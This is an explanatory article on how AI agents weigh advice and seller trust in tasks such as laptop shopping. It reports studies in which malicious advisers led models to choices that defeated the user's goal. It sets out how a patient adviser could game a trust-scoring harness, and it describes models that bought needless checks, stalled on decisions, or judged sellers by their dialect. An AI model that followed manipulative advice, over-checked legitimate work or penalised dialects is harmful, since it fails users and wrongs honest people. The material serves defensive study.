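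Without advice, the models succeeded 71% of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice cut it by 40.6. In the shopping tasks, malicious advice cut success from 68% to 22%, slightly worse than picking a listing at random. Being good at a task gave little protection. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75% of the web-navigation tasks alone and none with a malicious adviser, but there were only four of these tasks, too few to say much about one model.

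The researchers then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (would defeat the goal) to 1 (the best possible). Malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54, and every model rated the helpful ones higher. The models could often tell good advice from bad when asked, but they still followed the bad advice.

Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust. The instructions may have contributed, since they described the advice as what "another player" thought the agent should do, without hinting that this player might be hostile. The agent also had to reply with only its choice, whereas the rating required it to assess the advice. Still, other studies have found a similar gap between judging a source and acting on that judgement. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as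 more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to bet on the algorithm even when the expert had performed better. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes negotiating agents that identified a saboteur within a few games but did not reliably reach better agreements as a result.

### Weighing the adviser against the agent

If a model rates advice better than it acts on it, a developer can make the rating count. Robinson and colleagues built a *harness*, a program around the model, that asks it three questions in separate conversations:

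- What action does the adviser recommend?
- How good is that action, from −1 to 1? The model answers without seeing the adviser's message. Its answer is v.
- What would the agent do if nobody had advised it?

The harness also keeps a running score for the adviser, λ, which starts at 0.5. This is related to the benevolence weight but isn't the same, because an honest fool and a clever liar who give equally bad advice get the same score. The harness first works out the probability that the adviser is helpful:

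P(helpful) = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

It then moves λ part of the way towards that probability:

new λ = λ + step × |v| × (P(helpful) − λ)

Suppose a stranger tells the agent to buy a particular laptop, and the model rates this at −0.8. The probability that the stranger is helpful is 0.1. With the researchers' step size of 0.5, λ falls from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.34.

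Finally, the harness compares λ with τ (tau), the agent's rate of success without advice. If the adviser and the agent disagree, the agent follows the adviser only if λ is higher than τ. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on its own would ignore this stranger, whose λ is 0.34.

The harness updates λ before it chooses, and the results fit that order. If it had used the starting value of 0.5, no model in the programming tasks would have followed contrary advice, because all of them succeeded at least 60% of the time alone. Their scores would then have stayed at about 67% even with helpful advice, but with the harness they reached 83%.

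The table shows average success over all three kinds of task. The warning was a sentence telling the agent that the advice could be helpful or manipulative.

| Protection | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness recovered 36.4 points under malicious advice, about twice the warning's 18.1. But it lowered the score by 17.2 points under helpful advice, and the warning lowered it by 15.6. An agent that ignored all advice would have scored 71% in both cases. If half of all advisers were malicious, the harness would average about 70% on these tasks, which is no better than ignoring all advice.

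#### Why the harness rejects good advice

Most of this loss follows from how λ is calculated. After the first piece of advice gets a positive rating v, λ becomes 0.5 + 0.25v². For an agent with τ = 0.7, this exceeds τ only if v is above about 0.89, and ratings for helpful advice averaged only 0.54. Even a perfect rating of 1 raises λ only to 0.75, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time alone would reject every first suggestion that differed from its own choice.

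The small step is largely responsible. If the harness compared P(helpful) with τ directly, the threshold for v would fall from 0.89 to 0.4. The researchers' tests of other settings also suggest that the harness was too strict for one-off choices. With τ fixed at 0.5, the agent follows a first suggestion whenever it rates that suggestion above zero. In the shopping and programming tasks, this setting averaged 77% across malicious and helpful advisers, compared with 71% for the setting based on each model's real success rate and 67% for no advice. It did badly in web navigation, where the models gave even good links an average rating of only 0.05.

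An adviser can earn trust over several steps. If the agent rates each of his suggestions 0.6, λ rises to 0.59, 0.67 and then 0.73, so with τ = 0.7 the agent starts to follow him at the third suggestion. A patient swindler can exploit this. If the agent rates his fourth suggestion −0.2, λ falls only slightly and stays above 0.7, so the agent follows advice that it has rated as harmful. A developer could prevent this by also requiring v to be positive.

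The harness has another weakness in a marketplace, because it hides the adviser's message from the model that rates the action but still lets that model read the listings. In these tests the adviser and the sellers were different people. The seller of the $500 laptop wrote the listing himself, so hiding his messages would leave most of his influence intact. The harness also needs fairly accurate ratings. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, models rated bad moves too generously, and the simple warning worked better than the harness. An agent that can't judge an offer well from what it has read needs new evidence.

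### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the laptop costs $500 and is worth $700 to the user if it is genuine and nothing if it is a worthless fake. For $10, the agent can order a check that settles the matter. Let p be the chance that the laptop is genuine. The average gain from each choice is

buy at once: 700p − 500

check first, then buy if genuine: 200p − 10

walk away: 0

Checking beats buying at once if p, the chance that the laptop is genuine, is below 98%, and beats walking away if p is above 5%. For a user who would otherwise buy at once, the check saves $500 if the laptop is fake, so it is worth its $10 price if the chance of a fake times $500 is more than $10. For a user who would otherwise walk away, the check makes a $200 gain possible, so it is worth the price if p times $200 is more than $10.

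If the agent can't check, it should buy only if p is above 71%. Near that threshold, a small error in judging the seller could easily lead to the wrong decision. With a cheap and conclusive check, the agent makes the same choice whether p is 30% or 90%, so it hardly matters how well it judges the seller's character.

A good alternative makes checking less attractive. If the agent can buy an equally good laptop from a reliable shop for $530, the user gains $170 without risk. The doubtful laptop could save only another $30, so checking it makes sense only if p is above 33%. If the $10 check misses half of all fakes, it beats walking away only when p is above 58%, because some of the laptops that pass will still be worthless. The agent should therefore be careful about who carries out the check, since a seller who suggests his own repair shop may be offering an unreliable one.

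#### Do models check at the right times?

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios with partners who could make mistakes. The researchers had set every probability and cost, so they could calculate the best choice exactly. In 74 scenarios, the model first had to decide whether to pay to test one of two partners. Testing was a waste of money in 32 of these, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, making the best choice at every stage in 97% of the 324 scenarios.

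The seven models bought 108 needless tests in total, and 61 of these would have been useless even if free, because no result could have changed the right decision. An agent can avoid this mistake by asking what it would do after each possible result. If it would pay $480 for the laptop whether the battery is at 82% or 90%, it has no reason to pay to find out which.

Some models made the opposite mistake and skipped worthwhile tests, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 cases. Models also overlooked chances to learn about a partner by working with them. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 always bought a useful audit when one was for sale, but never arranged the work to reveal the same kind of information. For example, a company that wants 50 refurbished laptops could learn about the seller by ordering two first, even at a slightly higher price.

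Constant checking can also stop an agent from deciding. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes a game in which four agents had to combine answers to escape from a room. Checking a teammate's answer cost a coin. An agent that tried a wrong password died, and if nobody tried a password in a round, a randomly chosen agent died. Four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when a teammate was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking nearly six times a game and did worst in games where the teammate sometimes failed. Almost all its deaths came in rounds when nobody tried a password.

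That game is designed to penalize hesitation, so it can't show how much a shopper should check. It does show that a track record can replace some checks, but it matters what the record covers. If a dealer has delivered ten good chargers, that is little evidence about the quality of his laptops.

### Escrow and spending limits

A check makes a bad purchase less likely, while escrow reduces the loss if one happens. Suppose the user can tell whether the laptop is genuine when they open the parcel, and returning a fake for a refund costs $15 in postage. The table shows the average gain from each choice.

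| Chance the laptop is genuine | Buy without protection | Check first, then buy | Buy through escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$479 | −$4 | −$9 |
| 20% | −$360 | $30 | $28 |
| 50% | −$150 | $90 | $93 |
| 90% | $130 | $170 | $179 |
| 99% | $193 | $188 | $198 |

Escrow is slightly better than the check if the chance that the laptop is genuine is above a third, because the user pays the $15 only if something is wrong. The check is better for faults that appear only after the marketplace has released the money. With either protection, the agent can buy from sellers it doesn't much trust, which would not be sensible with a bank transfer.

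A spending limit is cruder, since the agent could lose $500 on a fake without breaking the user's $550 limit. It works best alongside a limit on the number of purchases, because an agent that can spend $550 ten times can lose $5,500.

Payment companies also need to know what the user agreed to. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, points out that today's payment systems are designed for a person who is present at the checkout. They offer little support for delegating authority to software or for proving later what the user intended. The Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, addresses this with linked records called *mandates*, one for what the agent is buying and one for the payment. Either side can use them as evidence in a dispute. They could show that the user never approved a $90 protection plan, but not whether the seller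 told the truth about the battery.

### When to ask the user

The user knows what they want and how much risk they will accept, but they can't tell the agent whether the laptop's battery is at 90%, and they may be as easy to fool as the agent is. The agent should therefore ask the user about preferences that would change the decision, and check the facts about the laptop without relying on the user.

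In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent can calculate whether to ask the user a question. The agent estimates how good its best choice would be without an answer, then how good it would be on average after hearing each possible answer. It asks only if the improvement is worth more than the user's time and effort.

Suppose the $500 laptop is certainly genuine but has a foreign keyboard layout. It is worth $700 to the user if they don't mind the layout and $450 if they do, and the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that they mind. Buying without asking gains 0.6 × $200 − 0.4 × $50 = $100 on average. Asking first avoids the bad purchase and raises the average gain to 0.6 × $200 = $120. Asking is worth $20, so the agent should probably ask. If the chance were only 10%, asking would be worth $5, and many people would rather not be interrupted for that.

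Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and cost. But the calculation depends on the model's guesses about what the user wants, so an agent that is wrongly confident about the keyboard won't ask.

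Asking too often can also turn approval into a habit. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) links this danger to long-standing research on how people come to ignore frequent alarms. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget of interruptions and separates questions about what the user wants from requests to approve a step. It puts confirmations required by a written policy in their own category. This distinction is useful because an agent trying to ask less should cut its optional questions first. It should still confirm a change of payee, even if it has already asked three questions that day.

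When the agent does ask, it should say where its information comes from. If it says "Shall I buy it? The battery is at 90%", the user may think the agent has checked the seller's claim. If it instead says "The seller says the battery is at 90% but hasn't sent a report. I can get it checked for $10", the user can decide whether to trust the seller or pay for the check.

### The costs of suspicion

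An agent that checked every offer would lose many of the best ones to faster buyers, even when checks are cheap, because checks take time. Suppose the $10 check takes a day, and there is a 20% chance that someone else buys the laptop meanwhile. If the agent has to buy without escrow, checking first is better than buying at once only when the chance that the laptop is genuine is below 91%, compared with 98% without the delay.

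It would also wrong many honest people. Suppose 5% of sellers are dishonest, and an agent flags 90% of the dishonest ones and 10% of the honest ones. Its d′ would be about 2.6, better than any model achieved in the tests by Basta and colleagues. Out of 1,000 sellers, it would flag 45 dishonest ones and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the sellers it flagged would be honest.

Those odds justify asking for a battery report, which takes an honest seller a minute, but they are far from enough to justify calling the seller a fraud or reporting him to the marketplace, which might close his account. The agent should save accusations for direct evidence, such as an edited report, and even then describe what it found without guessing at his motives.

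#### Judging sellers by how they write

The errors are worse if they fall mainly on certain groups. An agent knows little about a seller beyond his messages, and language models associate some ways of writing with bad character. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) gave the first evidence of this for African American English. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the work to Nigerian varieties, testing ten open models on 260 statements in four kinds of English. In tenant screening, African American English raised the probability of the word "shady" by about 23% compared with the same content in standard American English. Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of "corrupt" by about 68%. Models did not penalise Standard Nigerian English in the same way, and viewed its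 speakers slightly more favourably as tenants.

These figures measure how likely models were to produce certain words, not how they treated anyone, and some are hard to interpret. For example, Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet" as descriptions of a roommate. A model also wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them. But other studies found similar effects on judgements about people. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, found that six models marked down emails by non-native writers of Japanese, as Japanese readers did. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that age, religion and gender changed how far models trusted people, mostly in decisions about loans and donations.

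The evidence closest to the laptop case comes from *What's in a Name?* (2024), which asked models what a buyer should offer for a bicycle or a car. The models suggested much lower opening offers when the seller had a name common among Black Americans. Those models are old, and current ones may behave differently. But this kind of bias would be easy to miss in a shopping agent, because the user gains from the lower price and has no reason to complain.

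Giving the models a reference price made their offers almost identical. An agent buying a laptop can therefore base its opening offer on recent sales before it reads the seller's name. The table of facts that protects it from flattering descriptions would also limit the influence of the seller's grammar. The agent should decide whether to order a check based on the price, the payment method and the missing evidence, and apply the same rule to every seller. Otherwise, it might demand battery reports mainly from people who write in Pidgin and treat this as ordinary caution. Developers can test for this by sending an agent the same listing under different names and in different dialects, then comparing its offers, the checks it requests and how often it declines to buy.
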